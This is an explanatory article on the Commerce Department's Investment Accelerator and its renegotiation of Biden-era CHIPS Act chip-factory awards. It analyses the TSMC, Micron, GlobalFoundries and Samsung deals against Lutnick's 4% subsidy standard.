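# The United States Investment Accelerator and the renegotiation of CHIPS Act awards

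## The awards, the new office and what Lutnick asked for

The United States Investment Accelerator is an office in the US Department of Commerce that helps companies make large investments in the country and oversees federal subsidies for semiconductor factories. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 31 March 2025. The subsidies come from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that appropriated $39 billion for semiconductor manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research. By the time President Joe Biden left office in January 2025, Commerce had promised most of the manufacturing money to companies in signed contracts. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, thought some of those contracts were too generous and began renegotiating them.

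It is hard to tell from announcements how much came of this, because they tend to mix up a company's investment pledge (its public statement of what it plans to spend), the terms of its contract with the government, and the money the government has paid. A company can raise its pledge by $100 billion without any change to its contract or to what the government has paid it.

### How an award works

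Commerce published its first call for applications in February 2023. The CHIPS Program Office, which negotiates and monitors the manufacturing awards, reviewed the applications and offered preliminary terms to the companies it favored. These terms were non-binding and did not guarantee any money. The office then checked each company's plans and finances in detail and negotiated the final award, a signed contract promising direct funding, up to a stated amount, for named projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), Commerce signed the first preliminary terms in December 2023 and announced the first final award in September 2024.

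Officials set each award by estimating how profitable the project would be without a subsidy, then working out how much money would raise the profit to the minimum at which the company would go ahead. They counted other help, such as state grants and the federal tax credit for chip factories. The call for applications gave a guideline of 5 to 15% of a project's capital spending for direct funding. *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the awards ranged from 4.6% to 38.8% of projected capital spending, with a median of 14.2%. The project with the highest share had national security value and could not claim the tax credit.

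For 27 of the 40 projects, Commerce also obtained upside sharing, a clause that requires the company to pay the government part of any profit above an agreed threshold. The clause was meant to discourage companies from understating their expected profits to win a larger award, and officials did not generally expect to collect any money from it.

Commerce pays a company after it reaches milestones set in its contract, not when it signs the award. These milestones differ by contract and include finishing a building, installing equipment and reaching a minimum level of production. GAO counted 161 of them across the 40 projects, with expected dates from November 2024 to October 2033. The company pays for the work itself and sends Commerce proof that it has reached a milestone. Once officials have checked the proof, Commerce disburses the money, in effect reimbursing the company.

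GAO's follow-up report, *Semiconductors* (2026), explains when delays have consequences. A company can miss a milestone's anticipated completion date without penalty, but if it misses the due date, it forfeits the payment tied to that milestone. Each project also has a clawback date. If the whole project is unfinished by then, Commerce may demand back what it has already paid.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Commerce had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion in direct funding for 40 projects by the end of January 2025, along with $5.5 billion in loans to two of the companies. (GAO dates two of the 40 projects to June 2025.) A Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, *Trump's Commerce Pick Leaves CHIPS Act Direction Unclear*, put payments at $4.3 billion as of late January, about 14% of the direct funding. The Trump administration therefore inherited about $26 billion in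 promised funding, to be paid as projects met milestones.

### From the confirmation hearing to the executive order

Lutnick, then head of the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 January 2025. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether he would honor grant contracts that the government had already signed. Lutnick would not commit to that, according to Roll Call's *Commerce pick Lutnick defends tariffs funding freeze* (2025). "I can't say that I can honor something I haven't read," he said of the chip awards. But where money had already gone out, he promised to "rigorously" enforce what the companies had signed, so that taxpayers got "the benefit of the bargain".

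In his answer, Lutnick held the companies to their side of the contract but left the government's side open. This was a fairly ordinary response from a nominee who had not seen the documents. Manufacturing Dive (2025) noted that Lutnick was friendlier to the law than Trump and had called it an "excellent downpayment" on bringing chipmaking back. Industry and government officials generally regarded the contracts as ironclad, but some companies had worried during the negotiations that the wording left the next administration room to make changes.

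*Trump prepares to change US CHIPS Act conditions, sources say* (Stone, Potkin and Lee, 2025), a Reuters report from February 2025, cited two unnamed sources who said that the White House wanted to renegotiate awards and had signaled delays to some upcoming payments. The complaints at this stage were about conditions that Biden's officials had written into the contracts, including union labor on building sites and affordable childcare for factory workers, and had little to do with the size of the subsidies. One source said the White House also resented companies that took the subsidy and then announced large expansions abroad, including in China, although the law permitted some investment there.

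The only on-the-record confirmation came from GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of silicon wafers for chips, which had a $406 million award for plants in Texas and Missouri. Its spokesperson, Leah Peng, said the CHIPS Program Office had told the company that it was reviewing every direct funding agreement for conditions out of line with Trump's executive orders and policies. GlobalWafers had received no notice of any change to its own terms. It had not yet received any money because its first milestone fell later in 2025. Its chief executive, Doris Hsu, told reporters on 14 February that work was going ahead as planned. According to Reuters' *Taiwan's GlobalWafers says US investments progressing as planned* (2025), she said that if changes to the law affected the company, it would have to reassess its later investments and weigh expanding in the United States against producing in Taiwan.

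Trump went further and urged Congress to repeal the law. In an address to lawmakers on 4 March, he called it "a horrible, horrible thing" and said of the companies, "They take our money, and they don't spend it." That charge is doubtful, since Commerce pays only after a company has spent its own money. Trump wanted whatever was left to go toward the national debt, and he argued that tariffs would bring factories to the country more effectively. Congress did not repeal the law.

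The White House issued the executive order, *Establishing the United States Investment Accelerator*, on 31 March. It directs the commerce secretary to set up the Accelerator within 30 days, as an office to help investors with projects above $1 billion get through federal regulation, find sites and deal with state governments. Only one sentence concerns the CHIPS awards. It makes the Accelerator responsible for the CHIPS Program Office, which is to secure for taxpayers "the benefit of the bargain" (Lutnick's phrase from January) by "negotiating much better deals than those of the previous administration".

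The order does not address contracts that companies had already signed, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump creates U.S. Investment Accelerator to manage CHIPS Act* pointed out at the time. It does not define a better deal or specify what officials should do if a company declines to reopen its contract. It also requires officials to follow existing law in carrying it out, so it gave Commerce no new power to cancel anything. A company with a binding contract has no obvious reason to accept worse terms unless the government has some way to pressure it.

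A day later, Bloomberg reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that Lutnick had signaled he could withhold promised grants while he pushed companies to expand their American projects. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Chip Grants in Limbo as Lutnick Pushes Bigger Investments* (2025), the model was Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which had just added $100 billion to an earlier pledge of $65 billion. Between February and April, the reported aim had moved from removing conditions to getting more construction.

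The people who took charge of this work came largely from investment banking. Michael Grimes, who had spent 30 years at Morgan Stanley taking technology companies public, ran the Accelerator until January 2026. Bill Frauenhofer, Morgan Stanley's global head of semiconductor banking, became director of the CHIPS Program Office in July 2025. NIST's announcement, *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints Bill Frauenhofer as Director* (2025), repeated the phrase "much better deals". When Grimes left, Lutnick took over the Accelerator himself, according to Hoffman's *Top Trump administration dealmaker Michael Grimes returns to Silicon Valley* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) named a permanent successor, Andrew Silberstein, who came from real estate and private equity.

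By then the office handled more than the chip awards. It also held government stakes in private companies and had a central role in placing more than $1 trillion that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had committed to invest in the United States under trade deals. Hoffman said the office operated without formal authorization from Congress.

### The 4% test

Lutnick made his case most fully on 4 June 2025, at a Senate appropriations subcommittee hearing on his department's budget. Asked about the awards, he said that Commerce was "absolutely" renegotiating them, for the benefit of the American taxpayer. He called funding worth 10% of a project "overly generous". According to Manufacturing Dive, he said the right level was "4% or less" of a project's total value, and that the department planned to pay out "only if we get much more building in America". Tom's Hardware's *Trump admin renegotiating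 Chips Act contracts* sums up the argument: "We're getting more value for the same dollars."

Lutnick again cited TSMC, saying it had added its $100 billion without more government funding. According to Axios, he also told the senators that all the deals were improving and that the only ones not getting done should never have existed. Reuters' *Trump renegotiating Biden-era Chips Act grants, Lutnick says* took this as a hint that Commerce might scrap some awards.

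The number he was using is the subsidy share, which is the direct funding award divided by the company's planned investment. A company with a $1 billion award for a $10 billion factory has a share of 10%. Commerce could lower that to 4% by cutting the award to $400 million, which would save taxpayers $600 million but add no construction. Alternatively, the company could keep the whole $1 billion and raise its planned investment to $25 billion. The share would again be 4%, but the government would save nothing. It would instead get $15 billion of further investment, provided that the company builds it and would not have built it anyway. An award can even grow while its share falls, since $1.1 billion for a $30 billion plan is under 4%.

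"More value for the same dollars" describes the second route, the one with a public record. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly rescinded or reduced. The second route's weakness is that the ratio's denominator is planned investment. If Commerce counts public pledges, a company can pass the test by announcing more investment.

By August 2025 Lutnick's case for the new approach included Texas Instruments' decision to raise its American investment plan from $23 billion to $60 billion, according to the technology newspaper DIGITIMES. The increase reduced the company's $1.61 billion award from 7% of its planned investment to less than 3%. But almost a year later, the Congressional Research Service listed only TSMC and the memory-chip maker Micron as having raised the capital commitments for their subsidized projects, presumably because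 Texas Instruments' plan was company-wide.

Lutnick's 4% standard was very demanding compared with the contracts Biden's officials had written. It was below the 5 to 15% range in the original call for applications. According to GAO, only 2 of the 40 projects had awards worth 5% or less of their projected capital spending, and the lowest share was 4.6%, so none met Lutnick's standard. Those figures describe the awards as of July 2025, four months after TSMC's new pledge. GAO divided by the projected cost of the funded projects, while Lutnick divided by everything the company had said it would spend.

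Biden's officials had tried to find the smallest sum that would get each project built, which varied by project. If their estimates were roughly right, a uniform 4% would leave many projects short, but if companies had talked them into paying too much, Commerce could recover some of the money. Lutnick's remarks at the hearing, as reported, did not include a project-by-project estimate of any overpayment. Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, where Intel had $1.86 billion at stake at its Hillsboro site, granted that Commerce might strike a better bargain "to some degree". But he worried that reopening finished contracts would unsettle chipmakers and slow their projects, which would undo the benefit.

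### What the government could withhold or offer

The most direct pressure was delay. Commerce has to verify each milestone before it pays, so waiting hurts a company that has already spent the money. At the end of July 2025, officials were still reviewing 17 of the 35 disbursement requests they had received. Those reviews may have been routine, and nothing in GAO's account suggests otherwise, but Commerce could slow payments at this stage without formally breaking a contract. Companies with only preliminary terms were more exposed because Commerce owed them nothing. The Congressional Research Service counted twelve of them still waiting for a final award in June 2026.

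DIGITIMES reported that by August 2025 Lutnick wanted equity as well as larger investments, arguing that taxpayers deserve a stake in companies that receive critical government support. It also reported that the administration had agreed to take shares in Intel in return for funding.

Congress provided the main reward, a larger tax credit for investment in chip factories. The 2022 law set the credit at 25%. A budget law passed in 2025, after Lutnick's June testimony, raised it to 35% for facilities that enter service after 2025. Companies must begin construction before 31 December 2026 to qualify. If all the spending on a $10 billion factory is eligible, the increase is worth $1 billion, as much as the whole award in the example above.

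The 35% tax credit complicates the talk of "the same dollars", because a company that goes from $10 billion to $25 billion to satisfy Lutnick could claim up to $5.25 billion in credits on the additional spending. The grant would stay the same, but the total public cost would rise. The larger credit does lend his view of the awards some support in hindsight. Officials had sized them assuming a 25% credit, and a project that gets 35% needs a smaller grant to reach the same profit. However, Lutnick could not threaten to withhold the credit, because it is written into the tax code and Commerce does not decide who gets it.

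Trump had preferred tariffs from the start. In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. Stan (2026) explains in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the tariff covers logic chips within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, so it applies to the accelerators used for artificial intelligence but not to laptops. Seven exceptions narrow it further, including one for chips bound for American data centers, which are the main buyers of such accelerators.

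For a chipmaker deciding where to build, the broader second phase of tariffs mattered more. Trump's proclamation reserved the power to extend tariffs to semiconductors generally, to the machines that make them and to products that contain them. In February 2025, Hsu of GlobalWafers had already listed possible tariffs among the factors her company would weigh in choosing between Texas and Taiwan. A Commerce report that would help decide the future of the data center exception was due on 1 July 2026, but the department had still not published it in late August.

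## TSMC and Micron: larger pledges for nearly the same subsidy

According to the Congressional Research Service, two companies, TSMC and Micron, have brought their awards below 4% of their planned investment. Both did so by announcing more investment. Neither award shrank, and Micron's grew slightly.

| Company and date | Direct funding | Planned investment | Subsidy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, November 2024 | $6.6 billion | $65 billion | 10.2% |
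| TSMC, March 2025 | $6.6 billion | $165 billion | 4.0% |
| TSMC, July 2026 | $6.6 billion | $265 billion | 2.5% |
| Micron, December 2024 | $6.165 billion | $125 billion | 4.9% |
| Micron, June 2025, with research | $6.44 billion | $200 billion | 3.2% |
| Micron, June 2025, without research | $6.44 billion | $150 billion | 4.3% |
| Micron, July 2026 | $6.44 billion | $250 billion | 2.6% |

### TSMC's Arizona plans

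TSMC makes chips that other companies design, including most of the leading AI chips. It originally planned to spend $65 billion on three fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) in Phoenix, Arizona. In November 2024 Commerce awarded it up to $6.6 billion in direct funding. The Congressional Research Service puts the whole package at about $11.6 billion, which implies roughly $5 billion in loans. The subsidy share excludes these loans because TSMC would have to repay them.

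The project was already late by then. TSMC had delayed production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of workers who could install chipmaking equipment. It wanted to bring in specialists from Taiwan, and Arizona's construction unions resisted until they reached an agreement with the company in December 2023. A month later TSMC postponed the second fab, due in 2026, by at least a year, and cited uncertainty about its CHIPS award as one reason. That suggests the subsidy affected TSMC's schedule, although TSMC was still negotiating the award and had an incentive to say so.

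On 3 March 2025, TSMC announced another $100 billion of U.S. investment alongside Trump and Lutnick. It planned three more fabs, a research center and two plants for advanced packaging, which joins and encloses finished chips so that they work together. In July 2026 it added a further $100 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), this would pay for four more facilities, bringing the total to 12 fabs and packaging plants and $265 billion.

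### Was TSMC's pledge a renegotiation success?

Lutnick called 10% too generous and preferred 4%. Those figures appear to come from TSMC, whose March pledge had reduced the subsidy's share of its planned investment from 10.2% to 4.0%. If he based his standard on that result, TSMC's meeting it is not much of an achievement.

The dates don't fit a renegotiation very well either. TSMC made its March pledge four weeks before the executive order that created the Investment Accelerator. The Congressional Research Service says both companies raised their plans after Trump announced that he would renegotiate, but this is true only of Micron. TSMC's award also stayed the same size. GAO lists nine projects that Commerce added to the program between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, none of them TSMC's, so the extra fabs appear not to be part of its contract. If so, TSMC could build only the three original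 fabs and still collect the full $6.6 billion.

Still, the administration could put pressure on TSMC before the Investment Accelerator existed. Trump had been threatening tariffs on imported chips since January, and by February the White House was reportedly looking for ways to reopen the awards. TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, so it had a lot to lose from a tariff. This pressure seems quite likely to have affected the size and timing of the March announcement.

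The threat of losing the award seems much less likely to have persuaded TSMC. If Commerce had withheld the entire $6.6 billion, TSMC would have lost less than 7% of the $100 billion it was promising to spend. No company commits that much to protect a grant of that size unless it wanted to build most of those factories anyway or had something bigger at stake.

Commerce describes the July 2026 pledge as a result of the trade and investment deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. As announced, the deal pairs at least $250 billion of investment by Taiwanese companies with lower tariffs, and it lets chipmakers that build in the United States import a quota of chips free of the semiconductor tariffs. The quota depends on how much American capacity a company is adding, which gives TSMC a direct reason to announce more. If TSMC builds the four facilities, the administration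 can fairly claim some of the credit because of its trade policy, but the CHIPS contract had little to do with the pledge.

When TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced the July investment, he said it would expand advanced chipmaking and packaging capacity in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). The company's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said TSMC was expanding in Arizona because it expected demand for AI chips to stay strong for years, as Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC sees structural AI growth, expands Arizona capex*. TSMC's behavior supports this explanation to some extent, because it would have no need to build faster if it were announcing investments only to please Washington. In December 2025 it reportedly moved the start of mass production at its second Arizona fab up from 2028 to 2027, and an executive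 attributed the change to "AI-related demand from our customers".

But demand only explains why TSMC needs more fabs, not why it would build them in Arizona. It could have met the same orders from Taiwan, where it has built most of its fabs. Tariffs, the trade deal, the tax credit for chip factories and some customers' desire for a supplier outside Taiwan all bear on the choice of location, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

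### How much of the $265 billion is real so far

The $265 billion is a planned total that includes whatever TSMC has already spent on the first fabs, without separating that from spending still to come.

Sources disagree about the size of the plan. On 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, Trump said that the company's investment would reach $365 billion. EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026) treated this as a new $100 billion commitment on top of July's. But according to AiSeek's *TSMC adds $100 billion to Arizona plans* (2026), a news summary and a fairly weak source, TSMC confirmed that its plan was still $265 billion and that it had no timeline for reaching it. Trump may have counted July's $100 billion twice. If his figure is right, TSMC's subsidy is now 1.8% of its planned investment.

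Construction is better evidence of investment than the pledged totals. AiSeek reported that TSMC had five Arizona plants under construction at once. Work on the fifth began less than four weeks before the deadline for the 35% tax credit, which may help explain the timing.

### Micron's award and its growing plan

Micron, based in Boise, Idaho, is the only American manufacturer of advanced memory chips. Its main product is DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Stacks of DRAM known as high-bandwidth memory supply data to the processors in AI servers.

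In December 2024 Commerce awarded Micron up to $6.165 billion for two fabs in Clay, New York, near Syracuse, and one in Boise. NIST described them as the first step in a two-decade plan to invest about $100 billion in New York and $25 billion in Idaho. The award was 4.9% of that $125 billion, already close to Lutnick's benchmark. But much of the investment was many years away. When Micron signed preliminary terms in April 2024, NIST said the plan included $50 billion of capital spending over the next six years. The award was 12.3% of that amount.

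On 12 June 2025, eight days after Lutnick told the Senate about his 4% standard, Micron raised its planned investment to about $200 billion. BIC Magazine reports that $150 billion was for manufacturing and $50 billion for research and development. It also reports that $30 billion of the total went beyond Micron's earlier plans, for work including a second fab in Boise, modernizing a plant in Manassas, Virginia, and packaging for high-bandwidth memory.

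About two thirds of the $75 billion increase over the December 2024 plan was research. Micron needed a plan of $161 billion for its $6.44 billion award to be 4% of the total. Its manufacturing plan was $11 billion short of that, so it met the 4% test only by counting research. The CHIPS award pays for factories, and Micron already had its main research site in Boise, so it would presumably have spent some of the $50 billion there anyway. Commerce's page for the award, NIST's *Micron (New York)*, leaves out the research and gives expected capital spending of up to $150 billion over two decades, which would make the award 4.3% of the spending.

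Micron's award had grown by $275 million, for the Manassas plant. Biden's officials had signed preliminary terms for the same amount and plant in December 2024, according to Fierce Sensors' *Micron gets $6.1B from CHIPS for DRAM in NY and Idaho*. The Trump administration turned those terms into a binding contract, which it was not obliged to do. In NIST's *President Trump Secures $200B Investment from Micron Technology for Memory Chip Manufacturing*, Commerce described the money as "incremental" funding that accompanied the larger investment.

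Micron raised its plan again on 9 July 2026, to more than $250 billion through 2035, as workers poured the first concrete at Clay (Micron, 2026). The increase lowers the subsidy share to 2.6%. If research still accounts for $50 billion of the plan, the subsidy is 3.2% of the rest, so Micron would now pass Lutnick's test on manufacturing alone.

The $250 billion pledge differs from the old plan by more than the added $50 billion, because it runs only through 2035. The old plan's $150 billion for manufacturing was spread over two decades and included four fabs in New York. Under the schedule published in November 2025, construction of the third would begin in late 2035, and the fourth would follow several years later. Either Micron has moved those fabs up, or most of the $250 billion is for something else. Some of it will go to suppliers. *Micron boosts U.S. investment plan again, commits $250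 billion through 2035* (Rooprai, 2026) reports that Micron set aside $3 billion for the American supply chain, including $500 million to help fund GlobalWafers' plant in Sherman, Texas. The $500 million is more than GlobalWafers' entire CHIPS award of $406 million.

Micron attributed the July increase to surging demand for memory, while Rooprai also cited Trump's push for domestic production. Micron may also have had a competitive motive. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US*, noted that the announcement came a day before Micron's Korean rival SK hynix was due to list shares on the Nasdaq.

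### New York waits while Idaho speeds up

Commerce changed Micron's contract but not TSMC's. According to Construction Briefing's *Construction of semiconductor fabs on Micron’s $100bn campus faces two-year delay*, the final environmental impact statement for the New York site, published in November 2025, disclosed that Micron and the CHIPS Program Office had amended their funding agreement. They pushed back by two years the period in which Micron could start building the first two New York fabs.

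Micron delayed the planned completion of its first fab from the second quarter of 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, and of its second fab from the end of 2030 to the end of 2033. *Micron chip factories in Upstate NY will be delayed by 2-3 years*, a Syracuse.com report reposted by Nenni, gives almost the same dates.

After Micron sent it a version of the environmental statement, however, Tom's Hardware updated *Micron says New York chipmaking fabs still on track* (2025) to say that there were no delays, with construction of the first fab ending in 2028 and production starting around 2030. The delay is better supported, since the Congressional Research Service accepts it and the final statement's appendices include a revised construction schedule.

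Micron was moving faster in Idaho than in New York. In June 2025 it said that it expected its second Boise fab to open before its first New York fab. By July 2026 it expected the first wafers from its two Boise fabs in mid-2027 and late 2028. Tom's Hardware reported that about $1.2 billion of Micron's federal grant had also shifted to Idaho, cutting New York's part from $4.6 billion to $3.4 billion.

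If these dates hold, the country will have about as many new Micron fabs in 2030 under the revised plan as under the old one. The original award covered one fab in Idaho and two in New York, all due for completion by the end of that year. The revised plan has two in Idaho and one in New York by then. The gain comes in 2033, when the second New York fab becomes the fourth overall. Under the old schedule, Micron would have only just started building a fourth fab that year.

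The delay hurts New York in the meantime. It pushed back construction of a childcare center at the site from 2026 to 2028, for example, because the employees would arrive later.

The administration has a better case with Micron than with TSMC. Micron's June 2025 announcement came after the executive order, the amendment changed a binding contract, and the new plan included another fab. But Micron also kept its whole award and gained two more years to meet its New York deadlines. Commerce said that it had "streamlined" the Biden administration's policy requirements and that the Investment Accelerator would help Micron get permits faster. Micron also had its own reasons to favor Boise. It could build there next to its research center and avoid the environmental review that was delaying its project in Clay, New York, which involved filling in more than 200 acres of wetlands.

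### GAO's unnamed company

GAO describes an award holder that closely matches Micron. The company amended at least one key date for every milestone across two projects and added a new project to its award. Both existing projects are now due two years later than the contract first required. The company told GAO it delayed them so it could add a project in another location, which it could bring online more quickly.

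Micron has two delayed fabs in New York, a two-year contract extension and a fab in Idaho on a faster schedule. GAO also dates two of the program's first 40 projects to June 2025, when Micron announced its second Boise fab and finalized its Virginia award. The construction schedule for the second New York fab fits less well, because it slipped by three years, not two. The contract may have allowed more time than that schedule, which would explain the difference.

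GAO does not name the company, but it is fairly safe to infer that it is Micron. If so, Micron told GAO that it chose to delay New York to make room for Idaho, which differs from the explanations given publicly. Micron told local media that it had based the new timeline on how long fabs were taking to build elsewhere, such as TSMC's in Arizona. Onondaga County, where the site is, blamed shortages of labor and supplies. All three explanations can be true, but only the one given to GAO makes the delay part of a bargain with Commerce.

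GAO adds that the amendment moved the due dates and clawback dates as well as the anticipated completion dates. A company that finishes two years late under such an amendment therefore loses no money.

### What Micron has spent

According to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026), Micron expected its worldwide capital spending, including on its factories in Asia, to exceed $25 billion in the fiscal year ending in August 2026 and to be over $10 billion higher the year after. If most of the $250 billion was still to come in July 2026, Micron would have to spend about $26 billion a year in the United States alone, roughly its entire global capital budget for fiscal 2026. The plan is not out of reach, because some of the money would go to research, which is not capital spending, and the capital budget is rising. But it depends on the memory market, which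 has long gone through booms and busts. Micron said in the same announcement that it would remain "responsive to the market environment" in its supply plans.

Micron has barely begun spending in New York. The CHIPS Program Office approved federal payments for the project only on 16 December 2025, after completing the environmental review, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*. Micron broke ground in January 2026. By July it had directed about $675 million to New York contractors and suppliers, which it said was more than half the value of all contracts awarded so far. Those contracts therefore totaled less than $1.35 billion, or under 1.4% of the $100 billion Micron plans to invest in the state.

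## GlobalFoundries, Samsung and the packaging companies

GlobalFoundries, based in Malta, New York, makes older and more specialized chips for cars, phones and industrial equipment. With revenue of under $2 billion a quarter, it is far too small to promise to invest another $100 billion, as TSMC did. It has instead moved most of its award to different projects and given shares to the government.

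### GlobalFoundries' original award

In November 2024 Commerce awarded GlobalFoundries up to $1.587 billion, according to NIST's *GlobalFoundries (Vermont)*. NIST lists up to $1.45 billion of this for New York and $125 million for the company's plant in Burlington, Vermont. The New York money was mainly for a large new fab at Malta and an expansion of the existing one, which was to reserve some of its output for General Motors.

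GlobalFoundries estimated that these projects would cost more than $13 billion over at least ten years, with the CHIPS award covering about 12%. The company planned to spend considerably less than $13 billion of its own money, because the total included the award, more than $550 million from New York State and contributions from customers.

GlobalFoundries had already committed to the new fab in July 2021, without giving a schedule. The Congressional Research Service cites local reports from January 2022 that the company was waiting for the CHIPS Act to pass before submitting construction plans.

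On 4 June 2025, the day Lutnick described his 4% standard to the Senate, GlobalFoundries announced a $16 billion American investment plan. About $13 billion of that was already planned. According to Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*, the extra $3 billion was for research on advanced packaging, silicon photonics (chips that move data as light) and gallium nitride, a material used in power chips. None of it was for another fab. The larger plan lowered the subsidy share to 9.9%. GlobalFoundries would have needed a plan of almost $40 billion to reach 4%.

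In August 2025, after the government agreed to take shares in Intel, GlobalFoundries said the government held no stake in it. The government took a stake about a year later.

### Research money in return for shares

On 29 July 2026, GlobalFoundries (2026) announced a letter of intent with the Department of Commerce for up to $300 million to fund silicon photonics research. The government would receive a minority stake in return. *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (Jamison, 2026) describes the project as research on co-packaged optics, which puts optical connections in the same package as a processor so that data centers can move data faster with less power. The letter was one of seven such letters, worth $874 million in total, that the Department of Commerce (2026) announced that day.

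The $300 million would be new money from the CHIPS Act's research funds, whereas the original award comes from its manufacturing funds. Commerce had plenty of research money available because it had canceled about $7.8 billion of earlier research awards, according to GAO. In its September 2025 call for research proposals, Commerce warned companies that they might have to give the government shares or some other return.

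The photonics letter is separate from the research award of up to $375 million that the Department of Commerce (2026) finalized with GlobalFoundries on 8 September 2026 for making quantum computing chips. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries finalises $375 million CHIPS award* (2026) reports that Commerce will pay the award over five years as the company reaches milestones. Commerce does not appear to have finalized an award for the photonics research by early December.

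In September, GlobalFoundries issued 9.9 million shares to the government and recorded a $441 million charge, according to company accounts cited in *GlobalFoundries (NASDAQ: GFS) revenue rises 13%* (Rich, 2026). The timing suggests that the shares were for the quantum award. If they were for that award alone, GlobalFoundries gave up $441 million in stock for at most $375 million in funding, most of which it has yet to earn. It is rather puzzling that the company would accept terms so favorable to taxpayers, unless it expected the relationship to bring in other business.

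### The October deal

On 14 October GlobalFoundries announced that Japan would provide up to $21 billion for two new fabs at Malta. The money comes from the $550 billion that Japan promised to invest in the United States under its trade deal with Trump. GlobalFoundries will supply the technology, run the fabs and collect fees for at least 20 years. The American government and Japanese interests will own the fabs jointly, according to *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%* (Dina, 2026), which cites Reuters.

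Only the plans for the first fab are reasonably firm. It should cost about $10 billion and open in 2029, and GlobalFoundries expected to break ground before the end of 2026. The partners have until the end of 2028 to decide on the second fab. GlobalFoundries' chief executive, Tim Breen, said of that one, "We're not going to do it if the market isn't there."

Japan's money changed the purpose of GlobalFoundries' CHIPS award. Associated Press' *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York* (2026) reports a company spokesperson's statement that the earlier federal funding would now go to other investments. Commerce and GlobalFoundries amended the award to move up to $955 million, about 60% of the total, toward modernizing and expanding the company's factories in Malta and Burlington. The factories will make photonic chips, silicon-germanium chips for communications, and silicon interposers,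 the thin layers that connect chips inside an advanced package. The total award stayed the same, and GlobalFoundries agreed to raise its capital investment in the factories to $5 billion.

This looks like a step backward on the 4% test. If the whole $1.587 billion now supports that $5 billion of investment, the subsidy share is about 32%, up from 12%. If only the $955 million does, the share is 19%. Including Japan's $21 billion in the investment would lower the 32% to about 6%, but Japan is spending that money on factories GlobalFoundries won't own, so it would be odd to credit the company with it.

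But the test leaves out most of what the government gained. The original plan spread the Malta projects over a decade or more. The new plan has a fab opening in 2029 without a CHIPS grant, assuming that fab replaces the one in the 2024 award, as the spokesperson's explanation suggests. The government will own part of that fab. Commerce will also receive about 4% of GlobalFoundries under what the company's release calls a separate agreement (republished by Design & Reuse as *GlobalFoundries selected to operate two new semiconductor fabs in New York*).

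At September's share value, 4% of the company would be worth about $1 billion, close to the $955 million that Commerce moved. That may be a coincidence, since GlobalFoundries could equally have given up the shares in exchange for its role in the Japanese project, which should earn it fees for decades without the cost of building a fab.

Breen told Reuters that the government's stake would rise from 3% to 7%. The 9.9 million shares issued in September are only about 1.8% of the company, based on the share count implied by its reported loss per share, so Breen may have been counting shares still due under the photonics letter.

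GlobalFoundries gave up more than either TSMC or Micron in its dealings with Commerce, but it was bargaining over more than the old award, and the fab depends on Japan's trade deal. The company also still has much of its own $5 billion to spend. Rich reports that it spent $301 million on plant, equipment and intangible assets worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $5 billion is about four years of its total capital spending.

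### Samsung and the $119 billion question

Samsung's award would be much harder to bring into line with Lutnick's standard. In December 2024 Commerce awarded the South Korean company up to $4.745 billion for factories in central Texas, where it expected to invest over $37 billion. The award is 12.8% of that investment. To reduce the share to 4%, either Samsung would have to more than triple its planned investment, to about $119 billion, or Commerce would have to cut the award to about $1.5 billion, withdrawing more than $3.2 billion that it had promised in a signed contract.

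According to NIST's *Samsung Electronics (Texas)*, the award covers two fabs in Taylor for the most advanced logic chips, a research fab next to them, and an expansion of Samsung's older site in Austin. All of it should be running by 2030. Biden's officials had already reduced the subsidy once, as Samsung scaled back its plans. The preliminary terms of April 2024 had offered up to $6.4 billion for a plan of more than $40 billion.

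Little is known about talks since then. In August 2025 Reuters, citing a White House official and another person familiar with the matter, reported that Lutnick was exploring government stakes in Samsung, Micron and TSMC in return for their CHIPS funding. The Wall Street Journal then cited an unnamed official as saying that the administration did not plan to seek shares in TSMC or Micron, because they were increasing their investments, but that companies that were not doing so might have to offer shares. Samsung had not raised its Texas plan, so it could have been among them. By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no announced change to Samsung's award or planned total, and it used Samsung as its example of an award whose status was unclear.

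### What drives Samsung's plans

Samsung announced the Taylor fab in November 2021, before the CHIPS Act existed, and planned to start production in 2024. In December 2023 it postponed full-scale production to 2025. Some industry media reported that Samsung was pressing the government to pay out CHIPS money faster, so the subsidy may have affected the schedule, as it apparently did for TSMC. But Samsung also lacked a large customer for the fab, which a grant could not provide.

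In July 2025 Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract with an unnamed customer, running to the end of 2033. Elon Musk identified the customer as Tesla and said the Taylor fab would make its next-generation AI6 chip. The contract is worth over three times as much as the CHIPS subsidy, though Samsung must cover its costs out of the contract revenue. More importantly, the contract gave Samsung a reason to finish and equip a fab that might otherwise have stood partly empty.

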